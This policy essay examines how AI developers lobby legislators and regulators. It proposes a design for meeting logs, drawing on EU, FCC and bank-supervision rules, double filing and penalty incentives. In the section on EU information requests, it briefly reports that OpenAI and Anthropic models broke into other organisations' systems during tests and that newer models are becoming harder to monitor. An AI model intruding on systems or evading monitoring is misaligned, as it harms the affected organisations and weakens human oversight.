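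Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's version was weaker because it set no standards for evaluators, let them certify themselves, and made dangerous models very hard to block. The judge would not have to defer to the Commerce Department and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Both bills would override some state AI laws, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks.

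Hashim also sees improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. Drafting bills for legislators is common and lawful, and someone who offers a draft may want to hear objections before defending it in public.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would deal with some of the other objections. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told legislators about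 the planned rewrite.

Anthropic had been open about its interest in the subject. Its federal report for the second quarter listed AI safety standards, and in June it had published a policy framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes the framework and an accompanying essay in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for several severe risks. A careful reader of the federal report and the framework would have known that the company was lobbying on AI safety and publicly favoured a power to block dangerous models, but not how narrow that power was in the text legislators were reading, or that only a judge could use it.

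A meeting log would have helped show who had received the draft, which the leak left unclear. If members of Congress had to publish their meetings as Members of the European Parliament do, a rival group could have looked up the offices Anthropic had visited and asked them what the company wanted. Some might have shared the text. Instead, critics got it from Politico, and within three days Anthropic promised to change part of it. The company might have revised the wording anyway after hearing from legislators, but it had not announced any change before the draft became public.

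## What should a log of AI developers' meetings with regulators record, and what should it withhold?

A log of AI developers' meetings with regulators should promptly show who tried to influence a rule and what they asked for, and should show supervisory contacts later and in less detail. Regulators inspect, test and investigate companies as well as write rules, so copying the European Parliament's publication duty unchanged could expose security flaws, trade secrets and informants. The European Commission's rule excludes too much, because it permanently leaves most supervisory contacts out of the log. American regulators already use most parts of a better design, though no regulator seems to have combined them.

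### Lobbying and supervision

In the EU, whether a contact counts as lobbying depends on its purpose. The definition includes attempts to influence a law's "implementation" as well as its wording (Secretariat of the Transparency Register, 2025). An AI developer that asks the AI Office to read a safety duty narrowly is therefore lobbying, even though the law is finished. When the same developer answers the office's questions about whether it has obeyed that duty, the contact is supervisory.

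The AI Office's first formal requests for information are a clear example of supervisory contact, because the office chose the questions and the answers concerned each company's own conduct. It sent the requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable models, received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler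 leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

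The companies' answers may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed, so it would be reckless to publish them within two weeks, as the Commission must do with its minutes of lobbying meetings. The companies' names were evidently much less sensitive, since a spokesperson confirmed that both had received questions and replied, and this did no obvious harm.

Some contacts are partly lobbying and partly supervision. Suppose a developer spends 40 minutes explaining a model's test results to the AI Office, then 20 minutes arguing that future guidance should require fewer tests. If officials classify the whole meeting as supervisory, the public won't see the lobbying, but if they classify it all as lobbying, they have to publish the test results. They would do better to make two entries, one for each subject, with a shared meeting number.

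A workable rule is to put a company's request in the lobbying entry if it would affect other companies too, as a request for fewer tests would. A request for a smaller fine concerns only one company, but it is still an attempt to influence a decision. It could stay in the supervisory entry until the case closes and then become public.

### What EU law keeps confidential

The AI Act requires the Commission and other authorities to protect information they obtain while applying it. EU AI Act's *Article 78* lists what they must protect in particular:

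- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the article, gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. The article does not specify whether a meeting's date is confidential. A date and a company's name would rarely reveal a trade secret, but they could reveal that an investigation had started, information the article also protects. That is a reason to delay some entries rather than omit them.

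The article also lets authorities request only the data they strictly need and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. An official who waited a year to write a log entry might therefore find that the underlying documents had been deleted. The official should write a short summary at the time of the meeting, without protected details, and store it until its release date. The confidentiality duty also allows authorities to issue warnings, so a regulator could alert the public to a dangerous flaw long before the log showed how it had learned of it.

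Companies may be tempted to call almost anything a trade secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describe a 2024 decision in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court required disclosure in a competition investigation to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate", and weighed the investigators' needs against commercial confidentiality. A regulator could apply a similar test to each field of a log entry, because one entry may include both the details of a training method, which may well be a trade secret, and a request to postpone a deadline, which is not.

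The Commission's log leaves out more than Article 78 seems to require. Besides requested information, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) exempts meetings that form part of an administrative procedure under EU law. If the Commission opens formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, this exemption would probably cover its meetings with them about those cases. The decision does not provide for listing exempt meetings later.

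Even for meetings the decision covers, the Commission withholds the names of the company's representatives. The European Ombudsman has said the Commission should restore the option of asking lobbyists to disclose their names. The Good Lobby's *Meeting minutes charade* complains that the Commission also has "confidential minutes", more detailed than the published ones, which it releases only on request and with heavy redactions.

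### The FCC makes the lobbyist write the summary

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications in the United States, makes the outside party mainly responsible for disclosure. Its rules cover "ex parte presentations", meaning arguments made to its decision-makers without the other parties present. The FCC generally forbids these in some proceedings, such as disputes between companies, and requires no disclosure in others. In "permit-but-disclose" proceedings, anyone may lobby privately but must then file a public summary, as the FCC's *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?* explains. Most rulemaking falls into this group once the FCC has proposed a rule.

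Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permit-but-disclose proceedings*, a company that meets FCC staff on a Tuesday has to do the following:

- By the end of Thursday, it files a memorandum that names everyone who took part and summarises the arguments and data it presented. A list of subjects is not enough, and the summary generally needs more than one or two sentences.
- It files any documents it showed to staff.
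- It sends copies to the officials who attended, who can ask it to correct errors or omissions.

The FCC then lists new filings in a public notice, usually at least twice a week. If the company ignores a request for a correction, staff should report it to the agency's General Counsel.

The deadlines get shorter as a decision approaches. Once the FCC announces the agenda for its next meeting, it bans most private presentations on the listed items. A company that relies on an exception must file its summary the same day, which gives opponents a realistic chance to respond by their own deadline, the end of the next business day.

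A company that wants to protect a trade secret files the complete document on paper and a redacted version electronically, along with a request for confidentiality, so the public can see that information has been withheld and roughly how much.

The FCC also handles requested information better than the Commission does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings* normally requires new information that staff request during a permit-but-disclose proceeding to go into the public record. Staff can waive this if disclosure would interfere with an investigation, in which case they decide when and how to disclose the information. OpenAI said EU policymakers had requested its 2022 paper on the draft AI Act. Under a rule like the FCC's, that paper would have become public within days instead of months.

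The FCC exempts classified information and anything it receives under a promise of confidentiality that protects an individual from reprisals. It also exempts contacts about emergencies that threaten lives or substantial property, but staff must promptly put at least a summary in the record. That requirement would need changing for AI, because a prompt summary of an unfixed flaw could help attackers.

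The FCC's approach has two weaknesses. The duty to disclose usually starts only when the agency proposes a rule, so a company can lobby without disclosure while officials are still deciding what to propose. The company also describes its own arguments, and may make an aggressive demand sound like a technical comment. Staff can insist on a correction, but only if they notice the problem and are willing to complain.

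### Bank regulators keep supervision secret

Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, write the summaries. The Fed began requiring this in August 2010 for contacts about "potential or proposed" rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. In the same week, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, announced that it would disclose its senior officials' meetings, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FDIC announces open door policy for regulatory reform rulemaking* (2010). These policies produced some of the logs that researchers later used to count meetings on the Volcker Rule.

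Under its *Communications with the Public*, the Federal Reserve's disclosure duty now covers rules that it has proposed or that the law requires it to make. Disclosure about required rules can therefore begin before there is a draft. A similar duty for the AI Office could start when it begins work on guidance that the AI Act requires.

The same agencies keep almost everything about their supervision of individual banks secret, including examination reports and correspondence with the bank. They call this "confidential supervisory information". A national bank currently needs permission from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), to disclose most of it, even about itself. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) defends confidentiality as necessary for a "candid information exchange" with banks. In Senate testimony, Tahyar (2019) gives another traditional reason, financial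 stability. Bad news about a bank can cause a run, with depositors all trying to withdraw their money at once.

AI developers have no depositors, so the fear of bank runs does not apply to them. But AI regulators have a security problem that is worse in one respect, because news of a software flaw can show attackers how to exploit it, while news of a bad loan does not make the loan itself any worse.

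Information about banks can also stay secret long after the reasons for secrecy have gone. Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, an essay by the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown, reports that agencies have withheld records over 100 years old and deliberately destroyed others. In 2026 the OCC and the FDIC proposed allowing some disclosure after 25 years, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information*. Disclosure after 25 years would help historians, but it would come much too late for anyone who wants to improve AI regulation.

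Another part of the OCC's proposal would suit AI better. Under it, a business plan could be confidential in the regulator's files but not in the bank's own, so the bank could still share a plan it had given to the regulator. AI developers need the same freedom, because reporting a flaw to a regulator should never prevent a company from warning its customers.

### How much secrecy does supervision need?

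The best argument for wide secrecy is that regulators depend on information that companies volunteer. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, as 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But officials have to know what to ask for. An engineer might mention a strange test result in an informal call, but keep quiet if every call were publicly listed and needed a company lawyer's approval beforehand.

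Even a bare list of dates could reveal too much. There are only a handful of leading developers, so three urgent calls to the same company in a week would suggest to attackers that it had a serious problem. Investors might also react, as they did when the White House released its visitor logs.

These are good reasons to delay publishing reports of flaws and accidents, and to protect employees who contact the regulator. They are less convincing for formal requests, where the regulator can rely on its legal powers as well as goodwill. They do not justify hiding arguments about what a rule should require.

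The case for having no secrecy at all is that secrecy shields regulators from scrutiny as well as companies. Carmen Segarra, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly taped 46 hours of meetings. In one, a senior Fed official who supervised Goldman Sachs told colleagues he was deeply concerned about one of the bank's transactions and implied that he would demand answers. He then asked the bank only a brief, mild question, according to Gulf News' *Regulators can help with selective disclosures*. The New York Fed "categorically rejects" Segarra's allegations. The incident supports publishing full minutes, because a list of meeting dates would not have revealed it.

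Three authors who usually disagree about policy wrote in Open Banker in 2025 that extreme secrecy in bank supervision causes problems with accountability, complacency and "capture", in which a regulator serves the firms it is supposed to control. Zaring (2023) also argues that the US government should disclose more of its dealings with banks. The Brookings essay notes that examiners often know about practices that hurt consumers when the consumers do not. Its most radical proposal is to abolish confidential supervisory information.

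AI incidents can likewise harm people who have no contract with the developer. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a former rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高. A record of when companies report incidents would let outsiders check such complaints and see how quickly the regulator acted.

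A log should still withhold details that would cause harm if published, such as an unfixed flaw or an informant's name. But most flaws stop being dangerous once they are fixed, so permanent secrecy is rarely necessary. The least radical reform in the Brookings essay is to preserve every record and publish it after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its monetary policy deliberations after five years. For AI, a default of one year seems reasonable, but there is little evidence about which delay would best preserve candour, so a regulator would have to start with a guess and adjust it.

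### Three sample entries

The following entries are invented. All three involve the same developer and the same regulator, and use the same fields.

| Field | Talk about a draft rule | Briefing on an unfixed flaw | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place | 2 March, regulator's office | 9 March, secure video call | 16 March, restaurant |
| For the regulator | Head of the rules unit | Two security specialists | Head of the rules unit |
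| For the company | Policy director and an outside lawyer | Head of security | Policy director |
| Who asked for it | Company | Company | Company |
| Subject | Draft rule on safety tests | A way to make the model reveal customers' data | Draft rule on safety tests |
| What the company wanted | Tests once a year instead of before each release | Two weeks to fix the flaw before any public warning | A six-month delay to the rule |
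| Documents | Two pages of proposed wording | Technical report | None |
| Hospitality | None | None | EUR 80 per person, paid by the company |

The regulator stores all of this information, but does not publish it all at the same time.

| Entry | At once | Later | Never | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft rule | Every field, including the proposed wording | Nothing, unless the document contains a temporary secret | Genuine trade secrets in the document | The regulator's disclosure officer, if the company asks for a redaction |
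| Unfixed flaw | One contact added to a monthly total for all developers | Date, company, general subject, the company's request and the regulator's response | Details that would still help attackers, and any informant's name | The disclosure officer, on the security team's advice |
| Dinner | Every field, including the bill | Nothing | Private conversation unrelated to work | Nobody, because the rule leaves no choice |

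"At once" means within two business days, as at the FCC. For the talk about the draft rule, that deadline would let a consumer group read the proposed wording on 4 March and reply to the regulator while the rule was still a draft. The entry has to include what the company asked for, so a title such as "exchange on AI safety" would not be enough.

The disclosure officer should work outside the teams that deal with companies. Otherwise, a supervisor who had handled a case badly could decide how long to keep it secret. The company can argue for a redaction but should not make the final decision.

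The entry on the flaw would become public 30 days after the company fixes it, or after a year if there is no fix. The disclosure officer could extend the delay by six months at a time, but would have to record the reason and publish the number of extensions. Some flaws may never be completely fixed. For those, the log could eventually show only that the company reported a security problem on 9 March. The monthly total would show from the start that such contacts existed, without pointing attackers to a particular developer.

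The dinner is easier to decide on, but it is also easier to hide, because the Commission's rule exempts "purely private or social" meetings and an official might describe a dinner that way. The sample log would include any meal that a developer paid for, whatever the guests discussed, and any other meal at which they discussed the regulator's work. It would leave out a dinner between old friends who split the bill and talked about football. If the policy director mentioned the unfixed flaw during dinner, the official would add a separate supervisory entry for that part of the conversation.

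All three entries name the senior officials and the company's lobbyists. For junior technical staff, a job title should normally be enough. The FCC requires the names of everyone who took part, which makes it easier to notice a former official who now works for the company but might expose a security specialist to harassment. Unlike the Commission's log, which covers only heads of unit and above, the sample log includes contacts with junior staff because they are the most likely to discuss technical problems.

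### Double filing

If officials alone write the log, outsiders cannot tell how many meetings are missing. Double filing means the official and the company each report every meeting separately. The FCC's rule comes close, because the company files a report and staff can correct it, but staff do not normally make a separate list.

Suppose officials list 80 meetings in a year, the companies list 70, and 56 appear on both lists. Together, the lists contain 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different meetings. They can also be used to estimate how many meetings appear on neither.

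The officials listed 56 of the 70 meetings that the companies reported, or 80%. If they were equally good at reporting all their other meetings, then their 80 entries are 80% of the true total, which must be 100. In one step:

80 × 70 / 56 = 100

| | Companies listed it | Companies did not list it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials listed it | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Officials did not list it | 14 | 6 (estimated) | 20 |
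| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Ecologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Chance alone would make the estimate of 100 meetings uncertain by about six in either direction.

The method assumes that the two sides leave out meetings independently. That is plausible when an assistant forgets to file, but not when the two sides agree to keep a meeting quiet. Suppose both sides deliberately hid another 40 meetings. The true total would be 140, but the lists would still contain 80 and 70 meetings with 56 in common, so the estimate would still be 100. The 40 hidden meetings are probably the ones that outsiders would most want to know about.

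If both sides are more likely to leave out embarrassing meetings, the estimate will be too low even if they never discuss doing so. It is best treated as a rough minimum.

Copying has a similar effect. Suppose officials read the companies' filings first and added the 14 meetings they had missed. The officials' list would grow to 94 and include all 70 of the companies' meetings. The estimate would be 94 × 70 / 70 = 94, which wrongly suggests that no meetings are missing. Each side should therefore file before it can see the other's entries, and correct mistakes afterwards. The regulator should keep the original versions for the calculation.

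Errors can also make the estimate too high. If inconsistent company names hid six of the matches, only 50 would be counted, and the estimate would rise to 112. A fixed identification number for each company would prevent most such errors. Supervisory contacts need double filing too, but the regulator would have to keep both versions confidential until the release date. Until then, an auditor with access to both could publish the estimated total.

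A third source can help detect meetings that both sides have hidden. Suppose the regulator's visitor records and staff interviews identify 30 meetings with developers, and only 20 of them appear in either side's filings. The filings would then seem to cover about two thirds of all meetings. Dividing the 94 meetings in the filings by two thirds gives an estimated total of 141, which is close to the true total of 140 in the example and far above the first estimate of 100. But visitor records would miss the restaurant dinner and the video call, so an auditor would also need to check a random sample of officials' calendars and expense claims.

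## Would AI developers and officials comply with such a log, or get round it?

AI developers would probably report most of their routine meetings, because doing so would take little effort and journalists already follow their lobbying closely. They would have stronger reasons to hide a meeting that critics could use against them. They can also lawfully influence policymakers without meeting them. The evidence for these predictions is indirect and comes mostly from American lobbying reports, the European Parliament's dispute with Amazon, and what AI developers do now.

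### When does it pay to report a meeting?

A company that considers only its own interests will report a meeting when

chance of detection × penalty > cost of disclosure

Filling in a disclosure form takes time, but the bigger drawback of disclosing a sensitive meeting is that other people find out about it. If a developer asks a regulator to drop a safety test, for example, campaign groups that see the entry may ask for meetings to defend the test.

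Suppose disclosing a routine meeting costs a developer EUR 100 and disclosing a sensitive one costs EUR 20,000. The table shows the expected penalty for hiding one meeting, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. All figures are illustrative.

| Penalty | Cost to the developer | Expected penalty if the chance of detection is 5% | Expected penalty if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
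| Reprimand (bad publicity) | EUR 10,000 | EUR 500 | EUR 3,000 |
| Fine | EUR 100,000 | EUR 5,000 | EUR 30,000 |
| Six months without lobbying meetings | EUR 1,000,000 | EUR 50,000 | EUR 300,000 |

Even a reprimand is enough to make the developer report the routine meeting. With a 5% chance of detection, only the loss of access would make it report the sensitive meeting, but with a 30% chance, a fine would also be enough. A weakly enforced log could therefore contain hundreds of entries and still omit the most important meetings.

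Double filing, visitor records and random checks of calendars raise the chance of detection, while fines and access bans raise the penalty. A shorter form and a delay before technical details become public make disclosure less burdensome. The European Parliament's 15-day correction period weakens the incentive to comply, because it usually lets a Member who gets caught avoid any penalty.

Double filing, where companies and officials each log their meetings, could make the biggest difference. If officials report 80% of their meetings and someone compares the two lists, a company that hides a meeting has about an 80% chance of being caught. The expected cost of a EUR 100,000 fine is then EUR 80,000, four times the cost of disclosing the sensitive meeting. This fails if the official agrees to hide the meeting too, but officials usually gain little from secrecy and could face disciplinary action,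 so many would refuse.

A penalty also has to be credible. Suppose the chance of detection is 30%, but the regulator bans only one in 50 of the companies it catches. The expected cost of the ban falls from EUR 300,000 to EUR 6,000, which is too little to make the developer report the sensitive meeting. A moderate fine that the regulator imposes on every company it catches would work better.

Companies and officials do not always calculate like this. Finnish Members of the European Parliament publish far more meetings than Greek members do, although both face the same weak penalties. Some companies would report everything simply because the law required it.

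### What penalties have achieved so far

Most American lobbyists file accurate reports even though the government rarely punishes those who do not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a random sample of reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could document the income or spending in 94% of their quarterly reports and could document the names of everyone who had lobbied in 80%. Of the 95 lobbyists who answered a question about filing, 85 said it was very or somewhat easy. Federal prosecutors reported no civil or criminal action under the lobbying law in 2025.

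This is encouraging, but American reports do not list meetings, so they reveal little that a company would want to hide. Companies would have more to lose by honestly filing a log that showed what they had asked for. The law also does not require the auditors to look for unregistered lobbyists or check whether the reports cover all lobbying.

The check on political donations is more like double filing, because auditors can compare lobbyists' reports with a separate federal database. They estimate that 7% of these reports omitted at least one donation. Lobbyists amended all 14 incomplete reports in the sample after the auditors contacted them, though one amended report still left out a donation. Detection seems to have been enough to prompt these amendments without any penalty.

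Reminders work less well on lobbyists who file nothing. Congress referred 12,391 missing reports from 2016 to 2025 to prosecutors, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed only about 46% of them. Some of the remaining omissions are probably harmless, since many of the individuals involved no longer work for the firm.

The European Parliament has rarely used the harsher penalty of withdrawing access. In February 2024 it withdrew the badges of Amazon's lobbyists because the company had repeatedly refused to attend hearings about working conditions. Amazon was only the second company to lose its badges, after Monsanto in 2017, according to The Good Lobby (2024). The ban did not stop Amazon from lobbying. Kroet reports that Members declared 66 meetings with the company between June 2024 and June 2025, mostly about digital subjects such as the AI Act.

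Senior Amazon executives eventually attended a hearing on 28 January 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Hearing on working conditions in Amazon warehouses* (2026). Parliament then began to restore Amazon lobbyists' access badges, on condition that a committee could visit the company's premises, according to Agence Europe's *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle, regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026). The ban may have contributed to this change, but the change took almost two years.

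A ban on meetings would hurt more than the loss of a badge, but it would be awkward to apply to an AI developer because the AI Office has to keep talking to a company whose models it supervises. The Office could refuse lobbying meetings and hold only supervisory ones, but the company might then use those to lobby.

### Would compliance be better than in Parliament?

There is good reason to expect AI developers to comply better than Members of Parliament. There are only a handful of leading developers, so anyone could notice if one reported no meetings for a month. Reporters already follow lobbying reports closely. American companies had to file theirs for the second quarter of 2026 by 20 July, and Axios covered them the next day. Gold covered the third-quarter reports just as quickly.

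The AI Office also has its own staff and much stronger powers than Parliament's committee of Members, but a law on meeting logs would have to extend those powers beyond the AI Act.

Developers' own employees might also press them to comply. In May 2026, OpenAI staff challenged Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the company's links to a political campaign group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The company issued a public statement shortly afterwards. Employees might object to hidden meetings in the same way, if they knew about them.

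National security is the most obvious reason to expect worse compliance. Axios reports that in early 2026 Anthropic was lobbying about military procurement while keeping federal agencies informed about its latest models. Officials may have to classify some briefings about what a model can do. If the company uses the same briefing to ask for a change in procurement rules, an official could easily classify the request too.

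Governments also compete for AI companies' investment. The political scientist Charles Thibout told the news agency AFP that leaders often like to be seen with prominent AI executives, partly to attract some of their spending, as TechCentral.ie reports. A government that feared losing a data centre to a neighbouring country might exempt investment talks from its log. Conversations between friends are particularly hard to log, and Thibout adds that many executives befriend politicians to gain "privileged channels" to government. He mentions the close ties between Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and President Emmanuel Macron.

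Officials' dependence on developers for knowledge may be the most serious problem. An official might fear that if they report a company for a missing entry, its engineers will stop answering informal questions. That fear would weaken double filing, which works only if officials are willing to contradict the company.

### What AI developers say about disclosure

No leading AI developer appears to publish a list of its own meetings with policymakers, though nothing stops them. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* has headings for lobbying, memberships and political committees, but lists no meetings. It describes lobbying as giving policymakers "insight into AI and its societal impacts".

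OpenAI supports openness in general terms. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) calls on groups that campaign on AI to be "honest about whom they represent". The company also promises to be open about any change to its practice of not donating to candidates or super PACs. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

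The position closest to supporting a log is OpenAI's on data centres. OpenAI (2026) supports rules that require transparency about their water use, electricity use and agreements with governments, except where this would reveal security details, trade secrets or other commercially sensitive information. If the company decided what counted as commercially sensitive, that exception could cover almost any lobbying. Anthropic has also campaigned for transparency, but mainly about AI models. None of these statements commits either company to publishing its meetings or supporting a law that would require it.

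A developer could, without contradicting itself, support a compulsory log while refusing to publish one voluntarily. The first company to publish would show its rivals whom it was meeting but learn nothing about their meetings. A rule that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage.

### Trade associations

The gaps in the Brussels logs would matter for AI too, especially where companies lobby through associations. In the first quarter of 2026 the Data Center Coalition, an American industry group, spent USD 420,000 on federal lobbying, up from USD 123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios. A log would list the group's meetings under the coalition's name, without showing which members had wanted them.

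Sometimes who pays for a group matters more. The American Innovators Network opposed two state AI safety bills, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the network. A log of the network's meetings would not have shown that backing unless each entry also had to name the group's main funders.

### Political committees and fundraisers

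A meeting log would not record political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave USD 12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Gizmodo found these donations in federal election records. OpenAI describes them as personal and says it does not direct the group.

The group's non-profit arm, Build American AI, is harder to investigate because it does not have to disclose its donors. Its director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his work. Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had given any money. A rule requiring such groups to name their donors could settle this dispute, which a meeting log could not do.

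Anthropic has been more open about its political spending. Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* reports that Anthropic announced a USD 20 million donation to a group that campaigns for more AI regulation, arguing that "vast resources" had gone to opposing groups. In April 2026 the company also set up a committee that collects voluntary donations from employees, up to USD 5,000 a year each, and gives them to candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

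A log would not show this money, but researchers could compare the log with donation records to see whether donors get more meetings. The American experiment in which senior officials met known donors far more often suggests this is worth checking.

Fundraisers are harder to classify. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly hosted one about AI in March 2025 for Senator Mark Warner, who has introduced bills to regulate the technology. The event must have been arranged in advance, and AI was on the agenda, so it resembled a scheduled meeting. But under a rule like the European Parliament's, the senator could argue that it was campaigning, not legislative work. The rules for an AI log should specify whether it covers fundraisers.

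### Research grants and fellowships

AI developers also pay for research that policymakers may use. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program, which funds research on AI's economic effects and supports discussions of possible policies. Such research can be valuable, and a grant does not prove that the company influenced the results. But if a researcher with such a grant later briefed a legislator, a meeting log would probably name only the researcher's university. The log's rules could require outside experts to disclose any funding from AI developers in the previous few years.

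Fellowships could have a bigger effect. If a developer helped to pay for a technical expert in a legislator's office, the expert could advise the legislator every day without having a "meeting" with an outside organisation. Declarations of interests are better suited to this than logs, and in the European Parliament they already cover staff provided by third parties.

### Staff who move between government and AI companies

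In September 2026 OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer to oversee policy and partnerships in the north-eastern United States, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). She was chief of staff of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, and her father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Senate Democrats. Her job concerns state policy, and there is no evidence that she lobbies her father.

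A log that named individual lobbyists would show a former official's meetings with state officials, but not her hiring as a lobbyist or what she knows from her time in government. It would also have to leave out family dinners.

American federal rules require lobbyists to disclose in their reports any senior government jobs they have held. GAO estimates that 22% of quarterly reports may not have disclosed these jobs properly. The rule applies only to federal lobbying, so it would not cover someone who lobbied only state governments.

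### When is an AI product a gift?

A free AI subscription can be worth more than the European Parliament's EUR 150 gift limit or much less, depending on how one values it. Suppose a developer gives a Member a year's subscription that it normally sells for USD 20 a month. The figures below are based on invented costs of providing the service and an exchange rate of USD 1.17 to the euro.

| Method of valuation | Per month | Per year | Over EUR 150? |
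|---|---|---|---|
| List price | USD 20 | EUR 205 | Yes |
| Developer's cost for someone who asks a few questions a week | USD 4 | EUR 41 | No |
| Developer's cost for someone who runs long tasks every day | USD 60 | EUR 615 | Yes |

List price is the best basis for a rule because the Member can look it up. Only the developer knows what the service costs to provide, and even the developer cannot know in advance how much the Member will use it. The rule should also count a full year's benefits together. Otherwise, the developer could stay under the cap by giving the Member one free month at a time, each worth about EUR 17. A free version that anyone can use should not count, since the Member gets no special favour.

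Credits for using a model are easier to value because they have a stated amount. An official given USD 500 of credits for a personal project would have received a USD 500 gift, even if they left some unused.

A gift cap cannot deal with early access to an unreleased model, because nobody can say what the access is worth. Such access is clearly not a personal gift when a regulator needs it to test the model. But a developer might also give it to one friendly legislator, who could enjoy the attention and learn things that colleagues did not know. The legislator should have to declare the access whatever its value.

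Visits to a developer's offices at the developer's expense can be useful too, but they combine lobbying with free travel. A log for AI should therefore not copy the European Parliament's unlimited exception for travel to events. A regulator that needs to inspect a developer's offices should pay its own staff's fares.

### The $1 deals for US federal agencies

AI developers have also offered whole institutions their products at very low prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which arranges purchasing for the US government, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise to any participating federal agency for USD 1 for a year. The offer included training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. Six days later GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would charge agencies the same price for Claude. Subject to their approval, Anthropic's offer also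 covered the courts and Congress, whose members write AI laws. Google charged even less, at USD 0.47 per agency.

A gift cap would not normally apply to these discounts, although they were very large, because the tools were purchases and not personal gifts. Officials got a tool for their work, the price was public, and nobody had to hide anything from an employer. GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved about USD 1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million employees access to AI tools, which works out to about USD 400 per employee. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because agencies would have bought far fewer subscriptions at the normal price.

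The main worry is that agencies come to depend on the products. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement, argues that cheap introductory prices weaken agencies' bargaining position because employees get used to a tool and find switching disruptive. "Most people just stay with whatever it is", she said at an event described in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the AI deals.

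So far the price increases have been less abrupt than that argument might suggest. OpenAI agreed to a 50% discount on its usage-based prices for 27 months from October 2026. Anthropic extended its USD 1 offer to the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), then offered a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google's deal expired in mid-November and the company extended it again (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

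OpenAI's new deal has no minimum purchase either, so agencies can leave both companies without a penalty. But the bill can still be large after the discount. If 10,000 employees each used USD 10 of ChatGPT a month at normal prices, their agency would pay USD 600,000 a year after the 50% discount, compared with USD 1 before. An agency that could not easily do without the tool would have little choice but to pay.

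There is little sign that the deals led to favourable treatment. Within a year of its offer, Anthropic faced both export controls and its dispute with the Pentagon. The deals could have a subtler effect. For example, officials who use one company's product every day may come to see its design as normal and write rules that suit it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

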